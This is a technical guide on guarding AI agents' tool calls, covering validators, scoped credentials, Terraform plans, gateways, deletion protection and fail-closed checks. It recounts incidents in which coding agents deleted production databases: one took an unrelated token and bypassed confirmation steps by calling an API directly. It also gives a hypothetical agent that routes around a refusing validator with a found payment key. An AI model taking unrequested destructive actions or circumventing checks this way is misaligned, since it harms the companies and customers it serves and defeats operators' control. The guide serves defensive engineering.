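The software must first detect when a lookup matches more than one record. Many lookups return only the best or most recent result, so neither the model nor the validator can tell that there were others. For a refund or deletion, the lookup should request at least two results. If it returns exactly one, the request can continue. If it returns none, the agent should report that. If it returns two or more, the code should block the action until someone chooses, because a model that receives several records may just take the first.

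The question should mention whatever distinguishes the records, such as "Is this the kettle delivered on 3 March or the one delivered on 20 May?" Order numbers alone would make the customer search through old emails. If the customer answers by pressing a button, the software can send the chosen identifier straight to the validator, so the model cannot confuse the two again.

A search across several customers needs more care because it can reveal their personal details. If two people named Anna Berg have accounts, an agent that asks "Do you mean the Anna Berg in Leeds or the one in York?" tells an unverified caller where both of them live. The caller should have to supply the distinguishing detail or, better, sign in.

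When the only match for a name is approximate, the agent should show the user the full name and ask for confirmation, as a bank does after a close match. If a user asks to pay "Nordhaus" and the supplier list contains only "Nordhaus Handels GmbH", that may well be the right company, but the user could also mean a new supplier that isn't on the list yet.

Some ambiguity is harmless. If one order contains two identical kettles at the same price, it doesn't matter which line the shop refunds, as long as it marks that line as refunded. But if a deletion request could match either of two volumes, an agent running overnight with nobody to ask should leave both alone and report them in the morning, since an extra night of storage usually costs very little.

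## How should a region or deployment target be checked?

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database while working on a routine task in staging. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

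1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, met a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request, which contained the token and a volume ID but no environment or region.
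5. Railway deleted the volume. The call took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says the company did not know it could also delete volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token had the widest scope available and worked on everything in the account.

Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had already discovered this difference on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer describes deleting the wrong production volume through the same API call, and a Railway employee replies that the deletion is permanent.

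The backups seemed to be gone too. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could use, which was three months old, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that the customer has all its data back. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full" and reproduces Crane's confirmation of 27 April, which leaves open whether anything was missing.

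Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. He argues that Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions but relied on written rules that the agent ignored, and that Railway's API carried out an irreversible request without confirmation. Abdelwahab replies that the request was authenticated and that the API treated it like a request from any deployment script. He says Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part.

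Crane's claim that every Railway token is "effectively root" seems too broad, since Railway's documentation describes a token limited to a single environment. His complaint about the missing delay is stronger, because Railway had already thought the delay worth including in its dashboard. PocketOS also contributed to the incident by leaving a powerful token where the agent could read it and by not keeping a recent backup elsewhere.

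Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume ID. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is not evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation from the conversation, which in this case included the rules the agent had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. The command and the token are firmer evidence because Railway confirms both.

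### Ask the provider what the identifier refers to

The deletion request had no environment field that a validator could have checked. The volume ID alone determined the environment, and a person can't tell from a long random ID whether it belongs to staging or production. The validator therefore has to ask the provider what the ID refers to, read the account, environment and region from the answer, and compare them with the task:

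```text
check_delete(volume_id, task):
    if the task does not include deleting a volume: refuse
    copies = ask the provider for every copy under volume_id
    if the lookup failed or found nothing: refuse
    for each copy in copies:
        if copy.account differs from task.account: refuse
        if copy.environment differs from task.environment: refuse
        if copy.region differs from task.region: refuse
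        if a running service uses the copy: refuse
    allow
```

The software should fill in `task` from the engineer's ticket or session, not from the model's request. Otherwise, a model that picks a production volume could copy `production` from the volume's record into `task`, and the two values would match.

Suppose an engineer wants to delete the leftover test volume `vol_83c1`, and the task permits one deletion in the test account, in staging and in `eu-west-1`. The provider returns a single copy with those three values and no service using it, so the validator allows the request. If a comment on the ticket leads the model to write `vol_10aa`, the customer database, the provider returns `production` and the validator rejects the request. The validator also checks whether a service is using the volume, because somebody may have started using a staging volume again since the agent first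 read its record.

This would probably have prevented the deletion of the PocketOS database if the request had passed through the validator. The task didn't include a deletion, so the first line would have rejected the request. Even without that line, the validator could probably have caught it, because Crane and Abdelwahab both describe the volume as a production volume, and Railway's records contain the information needed to identify it as one. *Railway GraphQL Collection*, jason-tan-swe's third-party copy of the API's queries, includes an administrators' query that returns the environment, region and service for each copy of a volume.

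The agent sent its request directly from a command line, so a validator built into a `delete_volume` function would not have run. It is also unclear whether the ID referred only to production, because neither side has published the volume's record. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes a "volume instance" as a volume in a specific environment, which suggests that one volume could exist in several. If the ID covered both staging and production, a lookup that stopped at the staging copy would have approved the deletion, so the pseudocode retrieves every copy.

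Railway's command-line program does part of the check. It searches for the volume only in the selected environment and reports an error if it isn't there. It then asks for confirmation and, on accounts with two-factor authentication, a code. But the `--yes` option skips the confirmation, and the request the program sends contains only the volume ID. The agent bypassed these steps by calling the API directly.

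Comparing environments isn't always enough. In the 13 April deletion, one database service had two volumes mounted at the same path, and the customer deleted the one with the production data. Both volumes probably belonged to production, so the environment would have matched for either one. The validator would have needed another fact from the record, such as how much data each volume held. If a request is meant to remove an empty duplicate and the record shows 40 GB, the validator should reject it.

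### Use a credential that works in one environment

A stronger safeguard is to give the agent a credential that works only in staging. The provider then rejects any request to act on a production volume, even if the agent bypasses the company's validator.

Railway's *Public API* describes a project token as valid for a specific environment within a project. Railway can also return the project and environment a token belongs to, so the program that starts the agent could check this first and stop if the environment is production.

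On AWS, companies commonly put staging and production in separate accounts. A role in the staging account has no access to production unless somebody grants it. This separation is usually safer than labelling resources in a shared account, because a missing or incorrect label can expose a production resource.

However, the agent must not be able to find a more powerful credential. At PocketOS, a staging token wouldn't have helped while the agent could still read a file containing the account-wide token. Production credentials should be kept off the machine where the agent runs.

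Limiting the token the agent found to certain environments might not have been enough. PocketOS used it to manage domains, probably for its production services, so a narrower token would still have needed access to production. Railway's project tokens can delete volumes, according to a user report (0xsikipon, *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*). A token for production domains would therefore have needed limits on both operations and environments.

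The same report shows how narrow credentials can push people to use wider ones. Project tokens can't rename volumes, because the rename request includes a volume ID but not the environment that Railway needs to check the token's scope. Refusing the request is the safe response, but the only workaround 0xsikipon found was to use a workspace or account token. A company that needs this workaround should put the wider token in a separate program that can only rename volumes, and keep the token away from the agent.

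### Why a valid region can be wrong

A misspelled region usually causes an error, but many small mistakes produce another valid region. On AWS, `eu-west-1` is Ireland and `eu-west-2` is London, which is no longer in the European Union despite the `eu` prefix. If a company has promised customers to store their data in the EU, using `eu-west-2` would break that promise. EU data protection law also restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. It currently allows transfers to the UK under an adequacy decision, but not every country has one.

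Region names differ between providers. Google Cloud's `us-west1` is in Oregon, while AWS's `us-west-1` is in northern California. A validator should check the name against the right provider's list and then against the list of regions the company has approved.

Choosing the wrong region can also cost more. AWS charges more for most servers in São Paulo than in northern Virginia, and cloud providers often charge for moving data between regions. If an agent puts a new server on a different continent from the database it uses, the application may work but respond slowly and cost more every month.

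Providers tend to introduce new services and server types in a few regions first. When a request fails because the region lacks a service or server type, the agent may try other regions until one accepts it. The software should therefore stop the agent from changing the region in response to an error.

A wrong region can also make an existing resource appear to be missing, because many cloud APIs search one region at a time. Suppose the leftover volume is in Ireland and the agent lists the volumes in Frankfurt. AWS returns an empty list and reports success, so the agent may tell the engineer that the volume no longer exists. If the task was to make sure a database exists, the agent could create a second, empty one and connect the application to it. The factory agent made the same kind of mistake when it took an empty result to mean zero defects.

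The search function can prevent this by searching all approved regions and listing them in its result. "No matching volume in Ireland or Frankfurt" is much more useful than an empty list. If the search fails in one region, the function should return an error, since the volume might be there.

A new resource has no record to read the region from, but the company's code can choose the region by a written rule, such as storing European customers' data in Ireland. The model then doesn't need a `region` field.

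### Region limits for a whole organisation

The three largest cloud providers let a company restrict regions centrally. On AWS, this takes the form of a service control policy, which limits what the accounts in an organisation can do. This policy allows most services only in Ireland and Frankfurt:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyOtherRegions",
    "Effect": "Deny",
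    "NotAction": [
      "cloudfront:*", "iam:*", "organizations:*",
      "route53:*", "sts:*", "support:*"
    ],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": {
        "aws:RequestedRegion": ["eu-west-1", "eu-central-1"]
      },
      "ArnNotLike": {
        "aws:PrincipalARN": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/RegionAdmin"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`NotAction` lists the services that the policy exempts. Several are global services, such as the one for managing users' permissions, and AWS handles their requests in northern Virginia. Without the exemption, the policy would block staff from managing users because northern Virginia isn't an allowed region. A real policy usually needs more exemptions.

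The second condition exempts the `RegionAdmin` role, which staff could use to remove something from a forbidden region. The agent must not be able to assume that role. AWS also exempts the organisation's management account from all service control policies, so an agent should never run in that account.

The policy blocks searches as well as changes, so an agent that looks for a volume in Virginia gets a permission error instead of an empty list. The agent can still get an empty list if it searches Frankfurt for a volume that is in Ireland, because the policy allows both regions.

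The condition checks only the region that receives the request, not every place the request affects. An agent could send an allowed request to Ireland that sets up copying to a storage bucket in the United States. A company with strict rules on data location has to restrict copying separately.

Azure and Google Cloud have similar limits, but they mainly control where people and programs can create resources.

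| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Service control policy with a region condition | "Allowed locations" policy | Resource locations constraint |
| What it blocks | Most requests sent to other regions, including deletions | Creating or updating resources elsewhere | Creating new resources elsewhere |
| Main exceptions | Management account, exempted services and roles | Resource groups, which need their own policy, and global resources | Existing resources and services that don't support the constraint |

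None of these limits can show whether a request names the right volume within an approved region. On Azure and Google Cloud, they also wouldn't normally stop an agent from deleting an existing resource in a forbidden region.

Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written configuration, can also check the account. A developer lists the permitted AWS accounts in the settings:

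```hcl
provider "aws" {
  region              = "eu-west-1"
  allowed_account_ids = ["111122223333"]
}
```

Before changing anything, Terraform queries AWS for the account the credential belongs to and stops if that account isn't on the list of allowed accounts. This catches an engineer or agent still logged in to production after an earlier task. An agent that can edit the configuration file can also edit the list, so the check guards against accidents but doesn't replace a restricted credential.

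### Read the plan before applying it

Infrastructure tools can often show their changes in advance. `terraform plan` compares the written configuration, the resources that exist at the provider, and a *state file*, which records the resources that Terraform manages. It then lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. A deletion at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses, shows what such a list can reveal and what can happen when nobody reads it.

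Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, gives a fuller account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the site separate from the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, but he added it to that setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

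The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production resources. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the visible backups.

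The database held two and a half years of students' work. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One recovered table had 1,943,200 rows.

A check on the account or region probably wouldn't have helped, because production and the duplicates seem to have shared an account. Grigorev only later considered separate accounts for development and production. But a plan for the `destroy` command would have listed the production database, because Terraform works out what to destroy from the same state file. Code that blocked the deletion of any database would have stopped the command.

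Terraform can export a plan in a format that code can read, so the validator doesn't have to interpret text written for people. These entries deserve attention:

| Entry in the plan | What it means | What the validator should do |
|---|---|---|
| `-` | Terraform will delete the resource | Refuse unless the task names this exact resource |
| `-/+` or `+/-` | Terraform will delete the resource and create a replacement | Treat as a deletion, because a replacement database may start empty |
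| `~` on a protection or backup setting | Terraform will change the setting in place | Refuse if the change weakens protection |
| `+` on many resources that should already exist | The state file may be missing, or the region may be wrong | Stop and ask a person |

The last row describes the first warning at DataTalks.Club. A validator that checked only for deletions would have missed it, because the first plan listed existing resources as new ones to create.

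The software should save the plan to a file and apply that file, so that Terraform carries out the changes the validator approved. If the state has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects it. The agent shouldn't be able to run `terraform destroy` or `terraform apply -auto-approve` itself, since either could bypass the validator. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explains why limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

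Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of servers called clusters, offers a *dry run*, which tests a request without carrying it out. With `kubectl apply --dry-run=server`, the cluster fills in default values and applies its permission and validation rules, but doesn't save the result. This reveals errors that a check on the agent's own machine would miss, such as violating a company rule against programs with administrator rights. `kubectl diff` shows line by line how the request would change the current settings.

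The software should name the cluster in every `kubectl` command and compare it with the one the task calls for, because a successful dry run doesn't show that the agent has chosen the right cluster. `kubectl` normally uses the cluster in its saved settings. If that is production, a valid request meant for staging may pass its dry run there.

Dry runs can also leave out important consequences. If an agent does a dry run of deleting a namespace, which is a named group of resources, the output lists only the namespace, even though the real command would delete everything in it. The validator needs to list the contents first and should reject the deletion if they include anything not named in the task.

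### Why deletion protection still matters

Plans and validators help only when the agent uses them. Deletion protection is a setting on the resource itself, so the provider refuses to delete a protected database until somebody turns the setting off. This applies whether the deletion request comes from Terraform, a script or a dashboard.

After the DataTalks.Club deletion, Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both AWS and Terraform. He points out that someone can still remove it from the command line. An agent that receives the error "deletion protection is enabled" might remove the protection and try again, so the agent's credential should not allow it to change the setting.

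Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting covers less. It makes Terraform reject a plan that would delete the resource, but it doesn't affect requests that bypass Terraform. It also stops working if the agent removes the resource's whole entry from the configuration, because the setting is part of that entry.

A delay before permanent deletion helps when every earlier check fails. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through its API would get the same 48-hour delay as those in its dashboard. With that delay, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion and ended its outage quickly if somebody noticed within two days. Crane noticed almost immediately, but an unused archive could be permanently deleted before anyone looked for it.

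The delay can confuse an agent because the volume still appears in searches. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user, meirelon, concluded from this that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent might do the same, or try to delete a different volume. Railway's newer command-line program has a field that shows whether a volume is waiting for deletion, and the agent's software should read it before allowing another attempt.

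Backups need to survive the deletion as well. Railway's guide to database backups warns that volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume, and recommends exporting the data separately. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it, so he should find out if a backup is unusable before he needs it.

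## Where should the check run?

A validator can't stop a request that bypasses it, as in the PocketOS deletion. A company can put a check in five places: the model's instructions, the agent's own code, a gateway, the provider, or a review of the logs afterwards. A *gateway* is a separate service that an agent's tool calls pass through on their way to providers.

| Place | Information available | Who can alter it | Can a request avoid it? | Does it act before the effect? |
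|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The conversation and anything else in the model's context | The developer, and in practice anyone whose text the model reads | Yes, the model can ignore them | Yes, but they can't stop a request |
| Agent's own code | The conversation, the user's login and the company's records | The developers, and the agent if it can edit files | Yes, if the agent can reach a key or another tool | Yes |
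| Gateway | The caller's identity, the tool and its arguments, plus any records the company connects | The team that runs the gateway | Yes, if a key exists outside the gateway | Yes |
| Provider | Current balances, real owners and the state of each resource, but not the conversation | The provider, and the company's administrators where the provider offers settings | No, though the provider may check some routes less strictly than others | Yes |
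| Review afterwards | Everything in the logs, including the outcome | Whoever controls the logs | Yes, if a route leaves no log | No |

Instructions make good requests more likely and take almost no effort to write. For example, "If two orders match, ask the customer which one" is one line. But AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* warns that a hallucination or an injected command can bypass instructions.

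Code inside the agent can block a request. Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails*, documentation for a Java toolkit, describes how a developer can attach a check that runs before a function such as `transfer`. The check can read the function's arguments and the signed-in user's identity, and it can query a database. The agent is usually the easiest place to compare a request with what the customer said, because it already has the conversation.

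It is easy to leave gaps in checks like these. The sample code in AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* checks only a tool's text arguments before the tool runs, so it skips a refund amount passed as the number 11200. This does little harm in the sample, which looks for personal data and banned content, but a refund limit added in the same place would miss numeric amounts unless the developer noticed the text-only condition and changed it.

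AWS concedes that checks in agent or tool code are more robust than instructions, but argues that they become hard to audit once a company has many tools. AWS sells a gateway, so it has an interest in this argument, but the problem is real. A company with twelve agents that issue refunds may have twelve copies of the refund limit, and an update will eventually miss one. A gateway keeps the limit in one place but adds another service that can fail.

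A review can find errors that no automatic check looks for and help prepare a new rule, but it can't prevent a loss. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a `LOG_ONLY` setting, in which the gateway records whether each call would have passed but lets it through. By reviewing a week of refunds in this mode, a team can count the correct ones that the rule would refuse. The team first needs to know that AWS puts the decisions in traces, which are separate from the ordinary log entries. In a December 2025 test, Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* found that the ordinary entries looked the same whether the rule would have allowed or denied the call.

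### Every route to the provider

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure computer systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of them, *complete mediation*, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

Suppose the shop's agent has a `refund_order` function with a thorough validator, and also a command line for searching log files. Both run on the same machine, where any program can read the setting that holds the payment processor's secret key.

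1. The model requests a refund of 11200 for the kettle.
2. The validator refuses, because the customer paid €38.50 for it.
3. The model, still trying to complete the task, writes a command that sends the same refund straight to the payment processor with the key.
4. The processor accepts the key, finds that the whole €112.00 is still refundable, and pays.

The validator worked correctly, but the shop still overpaid by €73.50. This can happen without an attacker. At PocketOS, the agent searched for a token on its own after it hit a credential problem.

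The shop has to remove the other route, since a better validator wouldn't help here. That mostly means moving the key. The refund function can run as a separate service that holds the key, on a machine where the agent can't run commands, so the agent's machine has no key to send to the processor. Blocking traffic from the agent's machine to the processor adds a second barrier in case a key leaks.

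AgentGuard, the vendor of one in-code guard, tells developers in its *signed refund-policy sandbox* to keep the raw payment client out of the agent's tools. This is necessary but not enough if the agent has a command line, because an agent that finds the API key can contact the payment processor without the client.

Other routes are less obvious. An old key may remain in a configuration file, a browser may still be logged in to the processor's dashboard, or the agent may be able to start a deployment job that has its own credentials. General-purpose tools behind a gateway cause a similar problem. If the agent has a `run_query` tool that can write to the refunds table, its calls pass through the gateway, but a limit on `process_refund` doesn't apply to them.

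A company can test whether the agent could bypass the refund function by logging in with the agent's own system account and trying to issue itself a €1 refund without using that function. If the refund goes through, the agent could do the same.

Some platforms can block calls that bypass a gateway. AWS describes a configuration in which a program on AgentCore Runtime, its hosting service for agents, accepts calls only from the company's gateway. This protects the hosted program but not a payment processor hosted elsewhere.

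Providers can also fall short of complete mediation, as Railway did when it delayed deletions from its dashboard but not from its API.

### A refund passes through a gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's set of services for running agents, includes a gateway with published rules and examples. Its rule-checking component, Policy, became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A security team can write and change the rules without editing the agent's code, using either Cedar, an open-source language for permissions, or a compatible extension called Dogwood.

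AWS illustrates the process with a refund of 450. The agent sends the gateway a signed token that identifies the caller, and a tool call that names the refund function, order 12345 and the amount. The gateway combines them into an authorization request:

| Part | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | `user-123`, with the username `refund-agent` | The signed token |
| Action | `RefundTool__process_refund` | The tool call |
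| Resource | The refund gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context | Order 12345, amount 450 | The tool call's arguments |

The policy engine compares this request with every rule. The example has a single `permit` rule, which requires the refund tool, this gateway, the username `refund-agent` and an amount under 500 (`context.input.amount < 500`). The request meets all four conditions and no `forbid` rule matches, so the decision is ALLOW and the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. If the amount were 700, the `permit` rule wouldn't match, and the engine would deny the call because it denies anything that no rule permits.

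A matching `forbid` rule overrides any number of `permit` rules. In an example from the consultancy Xebia, one rule permits an expenses tool for amounts below 50, and another forbids it at 50 or more. The second rule, which looks redundant, still blocks a large expense if a colleague later adds a broader `permit` rule.

The table also shows that the gateway can verify little of the request. The username comes from a signed token, so the model can't change it, but the model chose the tool, the order and the amount. The rule doesn't compare the amount with the order, so a refund of $450 passes even if order 12345 was for $45.

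Another AWS example has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. A rule in AWS's article on Cedar forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The rule reads the current time from the system but the order date from the tool call's arguments. If the model writes last week's date for a two-year-old order, the rule allows the refund. The rule should read the order date from the order record instead.

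By default, a rule can use only a few facts. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists the caller's identity and the tool's arguments, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* adds the current time. A company can supply more through an interceptor, a separate function that the company writes and the gateway calls for each request. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an AWS post, describes a design in which an interceptor adds context to the request before the policy engine evaluates it. A shop could use an interceptor to look up the amount still refundable on an order. Because rules read only fields that the tool declares, the tool would probably have to declare a field for that amount, and the interceptor would have to overwrite anything the model had written there.

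Rules can also refer to earlier events in the same session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a rule that allows a transfer only if a balance lookup returned the same account within the past hour. The rule stops a transfer to an invented account, but not a mix-up between two accounts the agent has looked up.

Session rules can also limit totals over periods of up to 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. One example forbids transfers once their sum over five minutes reaches 3,000, so the engine allows two transfers of 1,000 and refuses a third. But the caller supplies the session ID, and a new ID resets the total to zero. AWS warns developers not to rely on these limits against a determined caller. The company's software should therefore create the session ID. Limits that apply across conversations also need a shared record outside the session, such as the refund budget in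 the shop's database.

Such rules can run inside the agent as well as at the gateway. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes a built-in way to do this with Cedar, the same language used at the gateway. But an agent that can edit its own files may be able to edit those rules too.

### Does "$500 or less" include $500?

A rule can run in the right place and still differ from what its owner meant. In April 2026, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gave a refund tool the requirement "Refunds are limited to $500 or less" but implemented it with `context.input.amount < 500`. The sentence below the rule also described the limit as less than $500. A refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement, but the `permit` rule doesn't match it, so the engine refuses the refund. The correct comparison is `<= 500`.

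This mistake blocks a correct refund but loses no money. It will still happen more often than other one-dollar errors, because prices and goodwill payments tend to be round numbers.

Other samples have similar boundaries. A `forbid` rule in AWS's documentation on validating policies blocks amounts over 1000, so it doesn't block a payment of exactly 1000. The rule in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* permits only amounts under 1000, so it refuses that payment. Either can be right, depending on what the company wants. In Quarkiverse's quick-start example, the amount must be positive according to the error message, but the code rejects only amounts below zero, so a transfer of 0 passes.

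Automated analysis is unlikely to find these mistakes. AWS's tools detect rules that never match, always match or conflict with each other, but `amount < 500` has none of these problems. Finding the error requires comparing the rule with the written requirement. Developers can also describe a rule in English and have a model translate it. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, "less than $500" correctly becomes `amount < 500`. An administrator who wants to include $500 should write "at most $500" and check the operator in the result.

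The best protection is to test the limit and the values on either side of it. For a limit of $500 in a field that counts cents, the test values are 49999, 50000 and 50001. AWS's tutorial tests its $1,000 limit with refunds of $500 and $2,000, which would each give the same result with `<` or `<=`.

### What should each side check?

Some facts are available only to the provider. A payment processor has the current state of the charge, including refunds that staff made by hand or another program sent a second ago. The bank that holds an account has the name of its real owner. A cloud host has a list of every copy of a volume and the services that use it. The company may have its own records, but they can be out of date.

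Other facts are available only to the company. The processor doesn't have the customer's message about the kettle or the price of each item in the parcel. It can't find out that refunds over €150 need a manager's approval unless the company can set that limit in its account. A cloud host can't read the ticket for deleting one test volume.

Each check therefore belongs with whoever holds the facts it needs, and many checks need facts from both sides:

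| What has to be true | The company's part | The provider's part |
|---|---|---|
| The refund isn't too large | Work out what the customer paid for the item | Refuse more than remains of the original charge |
| The money goes to the right payee | Take the payee's name from its own records | Compare the name with the account holder's |
| The agent stays in staging | Issue a credential that works only there | Refuse requests outside the credential's scope |
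| Nobody needs the volume | Compare the volume's record with the task | Refuse to delete a volume that a service is using |
| The payment follows company policy | Set the limits and refuse payments above them | Apply the same limits where its settings allow |
| The user asked for this | Compare the request with the conversation | Nothing, unless the company sends evidence |

The provider and the company should both run any check that both can run. The provider's check covers every request, including those made with a stolen key or by a forgotten script. The company's check can be more specific and return a more useful error. For checks in the last row, signed mandates are an attempt to give the provider evidence of what the user approved.

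A company should test the provider's checks before relying on them. It can use the processor's test mode to request a refund larger than the charge, or try to delete an unimportant volume while a service is using it. Documentation doesn't always describe such cases.

### What can change between the check and the effect?

A validator reads the record of the leftover test volume at 10:00:00 and finds that no service is using it. At 10:00:01, a colleague restores some data onto the volume and connects it to a service. The agent's software sends the deletion request at 10:00:02. The validator's result was correct at the time of the check but wrong by the time the provider acted on the request. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error.

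The gap can be much longer than two seconds. If a manager has to approve a refund, the request may wait over a weekend, and the customer may receive the money another way in the meantime. Permissions can also change during the wait, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

The request may also change after the check, for example when code converts euros into cents, fills in a default region or tidies up the text. Quarkiverse's toolkit runs several checks in order and lets a check rewrite the arguments. If a check that rewrites the amount runs after the refund limit check, the function receives a value that was not checked against the limit. The AWS design with an interceptor does the rewriting before the policy check, which is safer.

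Two programs can even read the same text differently. The refund below names the amount twice:

```json
{ "order_id": "ord_1047", "amount": 3850, "amount": 11200 }
```

The JSON standard discourages repeated names in an object but doesn't define how software must handle them. Many programs keep the last value, while some keep the first or report an error. If a refund request contains the amount twice, the validator could read 3850 and the processor 11200, and the customer would receive a different refund from the one the validator approved. The software that runs the check should reject repeated names, build a fresh request from the values it checked, and never forward the model's original text.

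The final check should run in the program that sends the request, after every conversion and any human approval. Earlier checks are still useful because they save the approver from reading a request that would fail anyway, but the program should read the important records again just before sending.

**Freeze the request.** Once the request has passed, the software can compute a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. The hash should cover the provider's address, the operation, the account and all the fields, because the same body sent to another address could have a different effect. In outline:

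```text
approve(request):
    if any check fails: refuse
    save hash(request), with an expiry time, as unused

send(request):
    find an unused, unexpired approval with hash(request)
    if there is none: refuse
    mark the approval as used
    read the records again, and refuse if they have changed
    add the credential and send the request unchanged
```

If the model or later code changes 3850 to 11200 after a manager's approval, the hash no longer matches and the software refuses to send the request. The software must find the approval and mark it as used in a single step, or two copies of the program could use the same approval. The agent must not be able to write to the list of approvals, because anyone can compute a hash, and the agent could add one for a request that no one approved.

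The software should keep the exact text it hashed. If it stores the fields and writes them out again later, their order may change, and the hash will no longer match even though the refund is the same.

AWS's sample rule for single-use approvals may not meet the single-step requirement. It allows a transfer if no transfer has finished since the last approval. If the agent sends two transfers together, the rule as written appears to let both through on one approval, because neither has finished when the engine checks the other. The spending cap in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* avoids this by deducting the money before signing the payment and restoring it if signing fails.

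**Make the request conditional.** Rereading a record shortens the gap but can't remove it, because the record can still change while the request is travelling to the provider. Only the provider can check a condition and act on it in one step. On the web, the usual method is a version label:

1. The validator reads the volume's record, and the provider includes the label `"17"`.
2. The software sends the deletion with the header `If-Match: "17"`, which means "only if the record is still version 17".
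3. A colleague has connected the volume in the meantime, so the record is now version 18.
4. The provider answers with error 412, *Precondition Failed*, and deletes nothing.

Systems vary in whether they let a request depend on a condition that they check before acting. Kubernetes lets a deletion specify the exact object and version it is meant for, and Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if its state has changed since the plan was made. Many payment and hosting APIs have no general equivalent, although they may enforce particular conditions, such as limiting a refund to the amount left. The condition also has to cover the changes that matter. A volume's version label may change when someone connects it to a service but not when a program writes new data to it, so a check on the label can miss the new data.

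Without a conditional request, the company can require its other software and staff to reserve a record before changing it, but that works only if nobody bypasses the reservation. For deletions, it is often simpler to disconnect the volume, wait a day and then delete it, because anyone who still needs it will probably notice before the deletion.

### When the validator can't decide

A validator sometimes fails to reach a decision because a database is down or a record is missing. It should then refuse the request, as in the payment checks that fail closed. Many validators do the opposite by accident:

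```python
order = find_order(order_id)   # returns None if the lookup fails
if order and amount > order.refundable:
    return "refuse"
return "allow"
```

This code refuses a refund only if it has found the order and the amount is too large. If the lookup fails, `order` is empty, the condition is false, and the code allows any amount. A safer validator refuses by default and returns "allow" only after every check has succeeded. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same default for access in general, and AWS's policy engine refuses any request that no rule permits.

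If the validator crashes or takes too long, the program that called it should treat the request as refused. A developer can test this by switching off the order database and requesting a refund.

Failing closed means that an outage of the order database stops every refund. For most shops, a delayed refund is better than a wrong one, and the software can queue the requests for later. A search for the shop's opening hours doesn't need the same protection. The company should decide which functions should fail closed before an outage happens, when nobody is under pressure to get things working again.

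An AWS gateway with any session rules rejects requests without a session ID. Adding or changing a rule also ends open sessions, and the next request in each fails with an error. The agent's software can start a new session, but the new session has no history, so an account that the agent looked up ten minutes ago no longer counts as looked up, and a running total starts again from zero. Companies should therefore avoid changing these rules at busy times.

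### What should the model learn from a refusal?

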